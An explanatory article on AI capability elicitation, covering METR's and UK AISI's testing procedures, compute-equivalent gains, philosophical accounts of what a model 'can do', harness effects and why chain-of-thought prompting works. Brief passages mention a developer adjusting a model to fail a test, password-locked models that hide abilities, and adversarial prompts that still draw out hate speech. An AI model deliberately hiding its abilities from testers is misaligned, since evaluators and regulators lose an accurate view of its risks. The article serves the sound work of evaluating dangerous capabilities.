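# How capability elicitation depends on knowing how an AI system was trained

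## What capability elicitation is and how it is done today

Capability elicitation is the part of AI testing in which testers try to bring out the best performance a system can reach. After a developer has trained a system, testers can change its instructions, its tools and the software that runs it, or train it a little further. Any of these changes can greatly affect its test score. Elicitation matters most when companies and governments test for dangerous abilities, because a low score may only mean that the testers set the test up badly. The practice developed around language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and much of the published method relies on what testers know about how developers make these models.

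In 2022, researchers at Google tested PaLM, a Google language model that came in several sizes, on school-level maths word problems. They used two versions of the prompt, the text fed to the model. One contained a few solved problems with their answers. The other also included the reasoning behind each answer, and the model then wrote out its own steps before answering. This written intermediate reasoning is called chain of thought. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, were the same both times, yet with the longer prompt it solved problems that it had failed with the shorter one. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calculated that the mid-sized PaLM gained more from the change of prompt than from a ninefold increase in size. The longer output took up to ten times as much computation per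 question.

### How developers make a language model

A developer first pretrains a language model on an enormous body of text. The model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word), and the developer adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more likely. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 model, on about 300 billion tokens. A pretrained model continues text. If someone types a question, it may write an answer or more questions, since both follow questions in the text it learned from.

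Post-training turns a pretrained model into one that responds to requests. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern. People wrote about 13,000 demonstrations of how to follow an instruction, and OpenAI trained the model further on them, a step called instruction tuning. People then compared several answers to the same request, and OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict which answer they would prefer. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, then made the model more likely to give answers that the reward model scored highly. Developers have since added reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code.

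Davidson and colleagues estimate that the two InstructGPT stages took roughly 0.1% and 0.2% as much computation as pretraining. Human raters preferred the results by a margin that would otherwise have needed thousands of times more pretraining, though Davidson and colleagues call this measure too optimistic because the reinforcement learning directly optimised rater preference. The model gained nothing on many standard language benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions). This kind of post-training therefore seems to have changed how the model responds to ordinary requests far more than what it knows, which is one reason a test can miss abilities the model gained in pretraining.

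### What the tests are for

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a system can do something that would help cause serious harm. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests new models, describes its testing in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Its testers look at help with chemical and biological weapons, attacks on computer systems, and whether a system can carry out long sequences of actions with little human oversight. Developers and regulators set thresholds for evaluation results in advance, and a system that crosses one triggers countermeasures. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, gives the example of a system that could substantially assist malicious users in cyberattacks.

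A score on such a test measures a model's performance under particular conditions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, call these conditions the operational context, which covers how the tester accesses the model, the model's settings and tools, and its budget of tokens or queries. Elicitation means changing those conditions, or lightly retraining the model, to get the best performance available. For now, a capability is something the system would reliably do under some conditions, though what it means to credit a system with an ability that a test has not shown is a question for philosophers as well as testers.

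The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test measured and the best performance reachable with more elicitation. Under-elicitation is testing that leaves this gap large. Nobody observes the best reachable score, so the size of the gap is unknown. A tester who works harder and gets a higher score learns that the gap was at least as large as the improvement. A tester who works harder without improving the score learns little, because someone may later find a better technique. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, notes that chain of thought and the techniques that followed it each raised the performance testers could reach, so it is hard to know whether a given negative result is meaningful. UK AISI conceded that its testers had a long way to go before they could claim to reach the "ceiling" that a well-motivated actor could achieve.

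Testers can also overestimate a capability by tuning their prompts on the same questions they later use to score it. The standard remedy, which UK AISI uses, is to keep one set of tasks for elicitation and a separate set for the final score.

### METR's guidelines

METR, a non-profit that studies how far AI systems can act on their own, published a detailed elicitation procedure for agents in 2024. An agent is a language model run in a loop by a harness (the software around the model, also called a scaffold) so that it can use tools and take many steps towards a goal. METR wanted a score that represents what the model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement by others, without the tester having to do all of that work. For example, people might steal the weights and train them further, or millions of users might find better prompts. An outside evaluator, one testing a system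 it did not build, also has to consider that the developer might have adjusted the model to fail the particular test.

The procedure starts with basic elicitation, in which the evaluator gives the model at least some fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) in following instructions, using tools and pursuing a goal. The harness must let the model write a chain of thought, run commands on a computer and see the output, and handle tasks too long for its memory. If several versions of the model or harness exist, the evaluator uses the one that scores highest. By the end of this stage, the model should be no worse than earlier models at basics such as following the format a tool expects.

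Next the evaluator works through a development set (tasks where practice is allowed), reads the failures, and sorts each into one of three groups.

A *spurious* failure is unrelated to the model's ability, and the same small fix would remove it on almost any task. For example, a bug in the harness may cut off part of the task instructions, or the model may refuse on ethical grounds, which a little fine-tuning usually fixes. The evaluator fixes all spurious failures, including any that first appear in the final test, where the evaluator can repair the fault and run the task again, patch it and let the run continue, or count the run as a success. The last option is reasonable because the aim is to estimate what the model would do after the repair.

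A *real* failure has no obvious fix. For example, the model may reason wrongly about a difficult technical concept or fail to use information from earlier in a long task. The evaluator makes a good-faith effort to reduce these failures on the development set, through training or a better harness, and counts any that remain in the final test against the model.

*Trade-offs* fall between spurious and real failures. For example, an agent may check each step so carefully that it uses up its token budget before finishing. Telling it to hurry would fix this failure but might cause failures on other tasks. METR lets evaluators either correct such failures in the final test, as if they were spurious, or work on at least the five most important types during development and count the rest as real.

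Development stops when no spurious failures remain and the evaluator has either dealt with every major type of failure or fixed the five largest causes and seen new ones appear. The evaluator then runs the final test on tasks held back until that point.

Elicitation depends heavily on telling spurious failures from real ones. METR's criteria for a spurious failure are that an attentive person without special knowledge could spot and correct the mistake, that GPT-4 could learn to identify it accurately, and that it keeps recurring in the same direction. If a model always treats tasks as easier than they are, the failure is spurious, but if it errs in both directions, it probably has a real problem judging difficulty. Many of the spurious failures METR lists look like leftovers of training as a chat assistant. For example, the model stops to wait for a human's approval, describes how to do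 the task instead of doing it, or claims that as a language model it cannot use the internet when it has a browser. Evaluators recognise these failures as shallow partly because they know what chat training rewards. METR does not draw that conclusion, but it follows from the examples, and it matters for systems whose training is less familiar.

The guidelines also list warning signs. Scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on six runs of one task suggest that something other than ability is affecting the results. Poor results on easy tasks suggest bad elicitation, and a much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests overfitting. METR suggests testing the elicitation procedure on a password-locked model, which is deliberately trained to hide its abilities unless the prompt contains a password. A sound procedure should find the abilities without the password. At the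 end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and ideally another team then tries to improve it.

METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses", based on its qualitative experience of testing models. It had not yet run a full evaluation by this method, and no experiment had confirmed that the three groups are natural clusters or respond to fixes as expected. This lack of evidence matters most for spurious failures, where the evaluator's judgement alone can turn a failed run into a pass. METR's partial answer is to have a third party read the transcripts and check the sorting.

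### The UK protocol and the figure of five to twenty

A year later, UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* standardised the institute's own experiments. The techniques are familiar: prompts that encourage planning, access to tools, several attempts from which the best is chosen, a harness, and groups of model copies that criticise one another. The protocol adds a checklist that requires researchers to set a baseline, decide on the type of analysis, run a pilot study and keep test data from leaking into development. They report successes and failures in a common format so that colleagues do not repeat the failures. For prompts and harnesses, the checklist includes finding and fixing glaring failures and trying every prompting technique that could help. The institute describes elicitation as part science, part craft, and treats the norms for its more intuitive parts as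 still changing.

UK AISI also bases the amount of elicitation on whose misuse a test is meant to anticipate, because a lone amateur and a well-funded group differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. Developers do not always do this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which rates companies' safety policies, gave one developer 50% on this point because its policy listed prompting, fine-tuning and tool use without evidence that these would match a real attacker's efforts.

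To show what is at stake, UK AISI puts the gains from elicitation on a par with five to twenty times more training compute (computation). The two numbers are those of Davidson and colleagues, though in their paper they do not mark the ends of a range. Most of the techniques they surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold one. Their unit is the compute-equivalent gain, and the calculation has four steps:

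1. Take a model trained with compute *C* and measure its performance *p* without the technique.
2. Measure its performance *p\** with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute *C′* that a model without the technique would have needed to reach *p\**.
4. Divide: the gain is *C′*/*C*.

Davidson and colleagues used results from other papers rather than running experiments, and those results often allowed only a lower bound. In the PaLM case, both sizes of model were trained on the same 780 billion tokens, so compute grows in proportion to size, and dividing 540 billion weights by 62 billion gives a compute ratio of about 9. Elsewhere they assumed that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. If multiplying compute by *R* adds *S* points, a technique that adds *d* points is equivalent to multiplying compute by *R* to the power *d*/*S*. For one method of checking mathematical solutions,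 the method added 8 points and 200 times more compute added 20, so the gain was 200 to the power 0.4, or about 8.

The formula can mislead where extra compute barely helps, because *S* is then close to zero and the gain becomes extremely large. For one combination of fine-tuning and majority voting on a hard mathematics benchmark, it gave a gain of 1.2 million, which should not be taken literally. Gains also vary by task. Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a translation system, beat a model with twenty times its training compute on arithmetic and factual questions, but did not gain significantly in translation. The chain-of-thought figure is inflated because the largest PaLM model had too little training for its size, and Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains with more recent models. The measure cannot be applied to many agent tasks, since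 a model without tools cannot attempt them at any size.

So "five to twenty" is a rough indication from language models of 2020 to 2023, and the gain is defined only relative to a family of models whose performance has been measured at different scales. The practical advice is more reliable. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so many people could afford it, and Davidson and colleagues conclude that a measured dangerous capability is a lower bound on what a model could do. They suggest a safety buffer, with protective measures that start before capabilities reach a dangerous level.

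### Guidance from 2026

Government bodies have since begun to write common rules. In January 2026 the US standards agency NIST released a draft on benchmark testing for public comment, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NAAIMES, an international network of public bodies that work on AI measurement, including the UK and US institutes, followed in July with *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network builds on NIST's draft, which uses the term "performance optimisation" for elicitation, and the network adds detail for outside evaluators.

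The network's definition is looser than METR's aim. Under it, elicitation should bring out as much ability as the purpose of the test requires, which need not be the upper limit of what a model can do. When comparing models, testers should therefore always score answers in the same way, but they need not give every model the same prompt, since a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what it can do.

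The network recommends splitting the data three ways and refers to the UK protocol for details. Two to five questions are for exploring by hand, 70 to 80% are for tuning, and 20 to 30% are for the final score. Testers must not look at this last group before the final scoring. A benchmark of 200 questions leaves around 45 for the final score, which gives a standard error of up to about 7 percentage points. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of questions matters more.

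Some of the advice concerns problems that METR could hardly have listed in 2024. Many models now have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much they write before answering, and testers should report it. The company that hosts a model may also run a compressed copy or format requests incorrectly, which makes the model perform worse without any visible error. The network therefore advises testers to compare a few early results with the developer's published scores and investigate any large discrepancy. Outside evaluators can make this comparison only if someone has published a score.

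The network doesn't cover agents, and instead refers readers to the NIST draft, academic work on agent reliability and benchmarks, and METR's example protocol for agent evaluations.

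## What it means to say that an AI system can do something

If we define a capability as something a system would reliably do under some conditions, we can distinguish what the system is able to do from what it did in a test. Cognitive scientists call the ability *competence* and the observed behaviour *performance*, a distinction they took from the linguist Noam Chomsky. A student can perform well in an exam without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite knowing the material because they panic.

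These examples depend on what a person knows, and philosophers disagree about whether language models know anything. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) therefore define performance and competence without mentioning knowledge. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They argue that AI researchers readily suspect that a system with a good score lacks competence, but rarely consider that a system with a bad score might have it. A system can fail because of what they call auxiliary factors, which are not part of the ability under test.

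One such factor is the format of the question. In an experiment that Millière and Rathkopf describe, Hu and Frank tested whether language models can tell "every child has studied" from "every child have studied". They asked the models which sentence was better and also compared the probabilities the models assigned to each. The probabilities often showed a better grasp of grammar than the answers did, because answering also required the model to make an explicit judgement.

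A model may also fail at a task because it has too little computation available. Geiping and colleagues built a model that repeats an internal step a variable number of times before it produces output. On a fill-in-the-blank question, it preferred the wrong word after a few repetitions and the right one after more, with the same weights. Interference inside the network may also hide an ability. Nanda and colleagues found that a small network had already formed a general method for a type of arithmetic while memorised answers still lowered its score on new problems.

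Millière and Rathkopf count a failure as auxiliary if it comes from parts of the system other than those that produce its successes. METR's evaluators similarly distinguish spurious failures from real ones, but they do so by reading transcripts, whereas Millière and Rathkopf's criterion requires evidence about the system's internal workings.

The criterion also depends on how people define the ability. Webb and colleagues reported that language models match people at analogies between strings of letters. Lewis and Mitchell then found that the models did worse with a scrambled alphabet, and concluded that they lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting letter positions, which the models do badly unless they can run code. Millière and Rathkopf find this reply plausible. But someone who thinks counting positions is part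 of solving these analogies could accept the same data and still side with Lewis and Mitchell.

### Success under some conditions

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, describe an "orthodox analysis" that they take to be the usual view among AI practitioners. On this view, a model can do X if and only if it reliably does X under some set of background conditions, which include the prompt and the settings. "Reliably" excludes luck, since a program that chose every token at random would occasionally write a correct proof. "Some" allows for a model that fails with one prompt and succeeds with another.

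Harding and Sharadin object that a model can give correct answers by coincidence. If the prompt reads "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?", a model that answers 57 is correct, but it has only repeated a number. This also happens in real tests. BERT, an early language model, scored well at judging whether one sentence follows from another, largely because it relied on three shallow rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell on examples that researchers wrote to make these rules give the wrong answer.

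One lucky sum does not refute the orthodox analysis, which requires success on many sums. But a tester could write a program that adds the two numbers in each sum and puts the total into the instruction. The model would then answer every sum correctly, although the program did all the arithmetic. Harding and Sharadin count any procedure that turns a question into an input as a prompting strategy, so the orthodox analysis wrongly implies that this model can add.

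### The conditional analysis

Philosophers have long linked what people can do to what they would do if they tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) calls this the conditional analysis: a person has the ability to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. Harding and Sharadin adapt it to AI models. They first fix what counts as a question and as a success, and then define ability as follows:

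A model can do X if and only if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X across questions whenever the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at doing X.

For convenience they describe a model that meets the "if" clause as *trying* to do X. In this thin sense, trying requires only that X predicts the model's output in varied circumstances better than other explanations do, and the model need not want or intend anything.

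They also propose a behavioural test for trying, which has two conditions:

1. The output changes when someone changes the input in a way that matters to X.
2. The output stays the same when someone changes the input in a way that does not matter to X.

Suppose a model answers 57 to the question "What is 23 + 34?" If it is trying to add, its answer should change when the tester changes 23 to 24, but should still be 57 when the tester asks for "the sum of 23 and 34" instead. A model instructed to output 57 fails the first condition because it gives the same answer whatever the numbers are. A model instructed to output a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second because its answer may change when the tester only rewords the question.

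The test also covers the program that inserts the total into the prompt. The tester can change the inserted number to 60 without changing the addition problem. The correct answer stays the same, but the model now answers 60, so copying explains its output better than adding does.

A model can try to add and still get the wrong answer. Suppose it wrongly answers 47 to an addition question, 48 when the tester changes 23 to 24 in the question, and 47 again when the tester rewords the original. The model is trying to add, and its failures are evidence that it cannot, at least under those conditions.

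The tester asks the model many questions under several sets of conditions, discards every output that is not an attempt to answer, and calculates the success rate among the rest. A model that refuses 60 out of 100 questions and answers 38 of the other 40 correctly has succeeded on 38% of the questions but on 95% of its attempts. Harding and Sharadin warn that the result becomes less reliable as the tester discards more outputs, particularly when the model attempts only a narrow range of questions.

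Recent machine-learning papers often define capability without considering whether the model is trying. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as within a model's capability if the probability of a correct answer, under a fixed computing budget, reaches a set threshold. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test items. These definitions keep testers from reading too much into a single answer, and they are easier to apply than one that requires measuring whether a model is trying. But a model that consistently refuses a task would score low under either definition, even if it could do the task.

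Distinguishing attempts from non-attempts also helps explain what training and prompting change. Reinforcement learning from human preferences makes models refuse to write hate speech, yet people can still obtain it with adversarial prompts. Harding and Sharadin infer that this training mostly reduces how often the model tries, without changing how often it succeeds when it tries. They argue that adding solved examples to a prompt gets the model to attempt the intended task, while chain of thought makes its attempts more successful.

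They acknowledge that the behavioural test has limits. In translation, almost any change to the input matters, so the tester may find no irrelevant change to make. Two explanations may also predict the same outputs in every condition. In these cases, testers may need to examine the model's internal processing. Millière and Rathkopf recommend this too, but warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", which means denying that a system is competent because its method differs from a human's. On their view, a network that has learned an unfamiliar but general way to add is competent at addition, while one that looks up memorised sums is not.

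### Where the model ends and its conditions begin

Any claim that a model can do something under some conditions depends on what counts as the model. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core function, which takes a list of tokens and returns a score for each possible next token. They treat everything around this function as background conditions, including the software that splits text into tokens, the rule that picks the next token from the scores, any hidden instructions and any filter on the output. They do this because testers vary these things when they evaluate a model.

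More generally, they propose that a feature counts as part of the model to the extent that testers hold it fixed across all evaluations. They regard the choice of which features to hold fixed as largely a convention. Carro and colleagues adopted this division in their evaluation framework, which lists a system's identity (its architecture, weights and version) separately from its operational context. Their framework does not include trying as an element.

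Where we draw the system's boundary matters when a company puts a filter on its model. If the filter blocks every harmful output, the product lacks the harmful ability, but the model inside it still has it. Philosophers say that the filter *masks* the ability, just as packing a glass in styrofoam masks its fragility. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the filter.

The convention of counting a harness that every tester uses as part of the model works less well for a new kind of system. If every tester used the same poor harness, the low scores it caused would be attributed to the model. By definition there would then be no elicitation gap, even though a better harness might raise the scores.

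### A Go program, a predictor and a fine-tuned model

Harding and Sharadin work out their account in detail only for language models that read and write text. They call it future-proof because it derives from a mainstream account of agents' abilities, and so should still apply if AI models become more like agents. But they leave open how to test whether other systems, such as those trained from scratch by reinforcement learning, are trying to do something.

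Consider a Go program that learned by playing against itself. A neural network estimates the chance of winning from each position, and a search procedure uses the estimates to choose a move. A tester who wants to know whether the program can lose on purpose cannot ask it to, because its only input is the board. In normal play the program never tries to lose, so it has never tried and failed. Under a literal reading of the definition, it can therefore lose on purpose.

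Harding and Sharadin discuss the same problem for a language model whose training worked so well that it never tries to produce hate speech under any prompt. Keith Lehrer's well-known example of the problem is a man with a pathological aversion to small red sweets. He would take one if he chose to, but he cannot choose to, so it seems wrong to say that he is able to take one. Mandelkern and colleagues offer a possible repair, which requires that some "practically available" action would lead to success if the person tried it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this proposal does not explain what makes an action available. Harding and Sharadin suggest that for a language model, availability could be the probability of producing outputs that carry out the action. By that measure, the Go program cannot lose on purpose in normal play, because it is very unlikely to choose the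 necessary moves.

The tester could, however, reverse the rule for choosing moves, so that the program picks the move with the lowest estimated chance of winning. This rule plays the same role as the rule that picks a language model's next token, which Harding and Sharadin treat as a background condition. The network would then be able to lose on purpose, if its estimates are good enough in such unusual games. Someone who counts the search procedure as part of the program would say that the tester had built a different program. Either way, the tester could make the change only by knowing that the network estimates the chance of winning.

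For Go, the behavioural test would also need to count equivalent moves as the same output. Rotating the board is an irrelevant change because it makes no difference to the game, but the program's move should rotate with the board.

A model that predicts where a thrown ball will land raises a different difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves the word "ability" for agents and their actions, and says objects have dispositions instead. Harding and Sharadin avoid the question of whether models are agents, and their test applies easily here. The prediction should change with the speed of the throw and stay the same if the ball is a different colour. But such a model never refuses or does some other task, so the condition about trying does little beyond excluding memorised answers and shortcuts. The condition also does not cover what the model could contribute to a larger system.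 If an engineer adds a planner, which uses predictions to search for actions that reach a goal, the result might be a robot that catches balls. Harding and Sharadin say that complex software around a model can amount to a new model, so the ability to catch would belong to the combination, and testing the predictor alone would not reveal it.

The last case is an ability that appears only after a little fine-tuning. Harding and Sharadin count the fine-tuned model as a new model, because they see no difference in kind between fine-tuning and the original training. Strictly, then, the ability belongs to the new model. But if the fine-tuning took very little computation, they consider that indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability, and they suggest that the computation required could measure how hard an ability is to elicit. Experiments are then needed to determine whether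 a particular run of fine-tuning revealed an ability or taught it. METR treats some fine-tuning as part of basic elicitation, so an evaluator who follows its guidelines may attribute to the original model an ability that, on Harding and Sharadin's account, belongs to the fine-tuned one. This may not matter for a safety test, since people who obtain the weights can fine-tune them too.

### Finding the right conditions

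Both the orthodox and the conditional analysis define ability in terms of whether suitable conditions exist, but neither gives a method for finding them. In Harding and Sharadin's protocol, the tester tries "several" sets of conditions and concludes that the model lacks the ability if none works. But an untried set might work, and there are too many to try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>47</sup> possible ten-token prompts.

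METR suggests checking an elicitation procedure on a password-locked model, which hides an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Entering the password is a background condition, so on either analysis the locked model has the hidden ability. But the definition doesn't help a tester without the password find that ability. In practice, testers narrow the search using what they know about the system, for instance by writing a question in a format that resembles the training data.

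Researchers have built systematic search procedures for some other AI systems. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (2021) describes each capability by a precondition, which must be true beforehand, and an effect. A capability counts as realisable only if the agent can reach the effect from every state that meets the precondition, which is stricter than requiring success under some conditions. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (2023) applies a similar approach to systems whose actions have uncertain results. For each capability, its algorithm works out which facts belong in the precondition and which in the effect by querying the system with the help of a simulator and discarding descriptions that the responses contradict, ideally until only one remains.

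The search is manageable because the researchers supply a simulator and a fixed vocabulary of facts. The resulting descriptions can cover only what that vocabulary expresses. Testers who want to know whether a model could help with an unfamiliar kind of cyberattack have no complete list of the relevant facts.

### Capability as a property of the whole system

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the model and the harness jointly produce every score on an agent test. Between steps, a language model has no memory except what the harness puts into its next input, so its ability to recover from an error during a long task depends heavily on the harness. They conclude that a score is well defined as a property of the whole agent, but becomes a property of the model only after further work to separate the model's contribution from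 the harness's.

To measure the effect, they ran three models with each of three harnesses on 100 programming tasks, twice for each combination. The minimal harness could not retry failed steps or check results. The improved one compressed the model's input and retried failed tool calls. The full one also checked each step and could return to an earlier state. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved.

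| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points. GPT-5.4 came first with the minimal harness, Kimi K2.6 with the improved one and GLM-5.1 with the full one.

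The experiment shows that a harness can matter a great deal, but it is weaker evidence that harnesses matter more than models. Zhang and colleagues chose models that were close together on a public leaderboard and designed the harnesses to differ, and they accept that their ratio would not hold everywhere. The rankings are also fragile, because with the improved harness Kimi K2.6 led GPT-5.4 by half a point, which is one run out of 200.

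Zhang and colleagues respond to the objection that separating a model from its harness is artificial. They agree that a company deploys the two together and should improve them as a whole, but they argue that anyone who wants to compare models still has to isolate what each model contributes, either by using the same harness for all of them or by varying harness and model systematically.

Philosophers distinguish *narrow* abilities, which depend only on something's internal makeup, from *wide* abilities, which also depend on its surroundings. A regulator who asks whether a product can help an attacker is asking about a wide ability, and testing the product with its usual harness and filters answers much of the question. To learn what thieves could do with the weights, the regulator needs to know what the model could do with any harness they might build. Attributing capability to whole systems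 does not make this easier to find out, because the tester must then search through possible harnesses as well as possible prompts.

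## Why prompts and chain of thought work on models trained on text

Testers cannot try every possible prompt, so they need a way to guess which ones will work. For language models, the best guide so far has been knowledge of how they were pretrained. A pretrained model continues text, so a tester can often get it to do a task by writing the beginning of a document that would naturally continue with the finished task.

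A tester can get a model to translate English words into French with a prompt such as "cheese: fromage, bread: pain, apple:". The most probable continuation is "pomme", although the prompt contains no instruction to translate. Researchers call this few-shot prompting because the prompt contains a few solved examples, whereas a zero-shot prompt contains none. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), applied the method to a model with 175 billion weights, specifying every task in text alone and leaving the weights unchanged. GPT-3 could compete with the best fine-tuned systems on some tasks but still struggled on others.

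Pretraining teaches models to infer a rule from examples because web text is full of glossaries, tables and quizzes with answers, in which every entry follows the same rule. A model that infers the rule from the first few entries predicts the later ones better, so training adjusts the weights in that direction. This skill is called in-context learning. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) mentions a more exact account by Xie and colleagues, which treats the pretraining data as a mixture of many hidden processes. On this account, the model uses the examples to infer which process is producing the current text. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) describes work by Chan and colleagues that traced the skill to "burstiness", the tendency of things of one type to appear close together in the training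 data.

It is unclear how much a model learns from the solved examples in its prompt. Kossen and colleagues found that models use the answers in the examples but cannot fully overcome preferences from pretraining. The examples therefore seem to work largely by getting the model to use something it already learned. This fits Harding and Sharadin's view that solved examples get a model to attempt the intended task.

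### Asking for steps

The chain-of-thought prompts that Google's researchers wrote for PaLM were also few-shot prompts, so someone had to write out the reasoning in every example. In May 2022, two years after GPT-3, Kojima, Gu and colleagues got much of the same benefit by adding one sentence to the prompt (*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*).

Their method prompts the model twice. The first prompt gives the question and begins the answer with "Let's think step by step", and the model continues with its reasoning. The second prompt contains the question, that reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and the model completes it with a number. Kojima and colleagues tried this on 12 sets of questions, mainly with a model from OpenAI's InstructGPT series. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two sets of maths word problems, MultiArith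 and the harder GSM8K.

| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Eight solved examples, without reasoning | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Eight solved examples, with reasoning | 93.0 | 48.7 |

Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to a prompt improved accuracy more than giving the model eight solved examples without reasoning. Examples with reasoning did better still, but their advantage shrank when their questions were of a different type from the test questions. The sentence also raised the largest PaLM model's accuracy on GSM8K from 12.5% to 43.0%.

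The gain did not appear on every task. Accuracy changed little on two sets of easier arithmetic problems, which need only a step or so, and fell from 68.8% to 64.6% on a set of common-sense questions. Some of the gains also depended on how the tester asked for the final answer. On StrategyQA, which tests reasoning over several facts, reasoning in steps raised the score from 12.7% to 54.8% when the closing phrase named the expected answer format. When Kojima and colleagues used the plain phrase "The answer is" instead, the model scored 54.3% without steps and 52.3% with them, so most of the apparent improvement on this test came from the format of the answer. The choice of phrase hardly mattered on GSM8K.

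### Why intermediate steps help

Writing out steps can improve a model's answer even though it gives the model no new information about the world. Prystawski and colleagues argue that this happens because of which facts appear together in the training data. Their example is the question "What is the climate of France's capital?" Wikipedia's pages on countries name the capital, and its pages on cities describe the climate, but a page on a country rarely describes the climate of its capital. A model that must answer immediately depends on a connection it has seldom seen. If it first writes that the capital is Paris, it can use two connections it has seen often.

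Three variables are enough to show how this works. Let *A* be whether the wind blows from the west, *B* whether it rains, and *C* whether the local football club cancels its match. The wind affects the match only through the rain. Suppose that:

- the wind blows from the west on half of all days;
- it rains on 90% of days with a west wind and on 10% of other days;
- the club cancels 80% of matches on rainy days and 20% on dry days.

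The training data consist of weather reports, which mention wind and rain, and club notices, which mention rain and cancellations. No document mentions both the wind and the match, so *A* and *C* never appear together. Now a tester tells the model that the wind is from the west and asks how likely a cancellation is. The correct answer adds up the two ways it can happen:

P(*C* | *A*) = P(*C* | rain) × P(rain | *A*) + P(*C* | dry) × P(dry | *A*) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

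A model that answers directly has no data on how *C* depends on *A*, so its best estimate is the overall cancellation rate of 50%. A model that writes the weather first will write "rain" in 90% of attempts and then put the chance of cancellation at 80%. In the other 10%, it will write "dry" and put the chance at 20%. Over many attempts, its estimates average 74%.

Prystawski and colleagues prove a more general version for chains of any length, where the model has seen only neighbouring pairs of variables. In their proof, the model's estimate for each neighbouring pair blends the true probability with an even spread over all possible values. For a pair it has never seen, it uses only the even spread. If the even spread makes up 10% of the blend in the football example, the model estimates the chance of rain at 86% instead of 90%, and the chance of cancellation at 77% on rainy days and 23%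 on dry ones. Chaining these estimates gives about a 69% chance of cancellation, which is 5 percentage points from the truth, compared with 24 points for the direct answer.

Prystawski and colleagues then tested whether real networks behave this way. They built ten artificial worlds, each with 100 yes-or-no variables that influence one another, and trained a small model from scratch on a million samples from each world. Each sample listed only variables that lay close together in the web of influences. They also kept 25 pairs of strongly related variables from appearing in the same sample, then asked the model to predict one member of each pair from the other. Its predictions were much more accurate when it first wrote out values for other variables. Letting the model choose these variables worked about as well as giving it the ideal ones.

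The control experiments show when steps do not help:

- Irrelevant intermediate variables brought no improvement.
- When each sample listed almost every variable at once, answering in steps was no better than answering directly.
- When samples grouped variables that had little influence on one another, the model learned no reliable links to chain together.
- For pairs that had appeared together in training, the direct answer was already almost perfect.

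The argument relies on data that show strong connections in small overlapping pieces, and on a model that can write down a value and then use it as input. It doesn't depend on language, since the variables had names like X42 and the samples were lists of values. Averaging over several chains also matters, because a single chain may go through the wrong intermediate value. This helps explain why testers sample several chains of thought and take the most common answer, which raised the largest PaLM's zero-shot score on GSM8K from 43.0% to 70.1%.

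Prystawski and colleagues note that their worlds are far simpler than ordinary text, and that their results apply better to prompts that only ask for steps than to prompts with worked examples. They also note that their theory does not explain why their trained networks used the overall rate for pairs they had not seen, rather than the even spread that the proof predicts.

### One cipher, very different scores

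If prompts work by drawing on pretraining, the abilities they elicit should be strongest where the training text was richest. McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). Autoregression here means predicting each word from the words before it.

One task McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu". The method for decoding is the same for every shift, so a person who can undo a shift of 3 can also undo a shift of 2. They told GPT-4 which shift they had used, showed it one example and asked it to decode 100 ordinary sentences. It decoded 82% correctly with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It scored around 50% with a shift of 13 and below 3% with all the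 remaining shifts.

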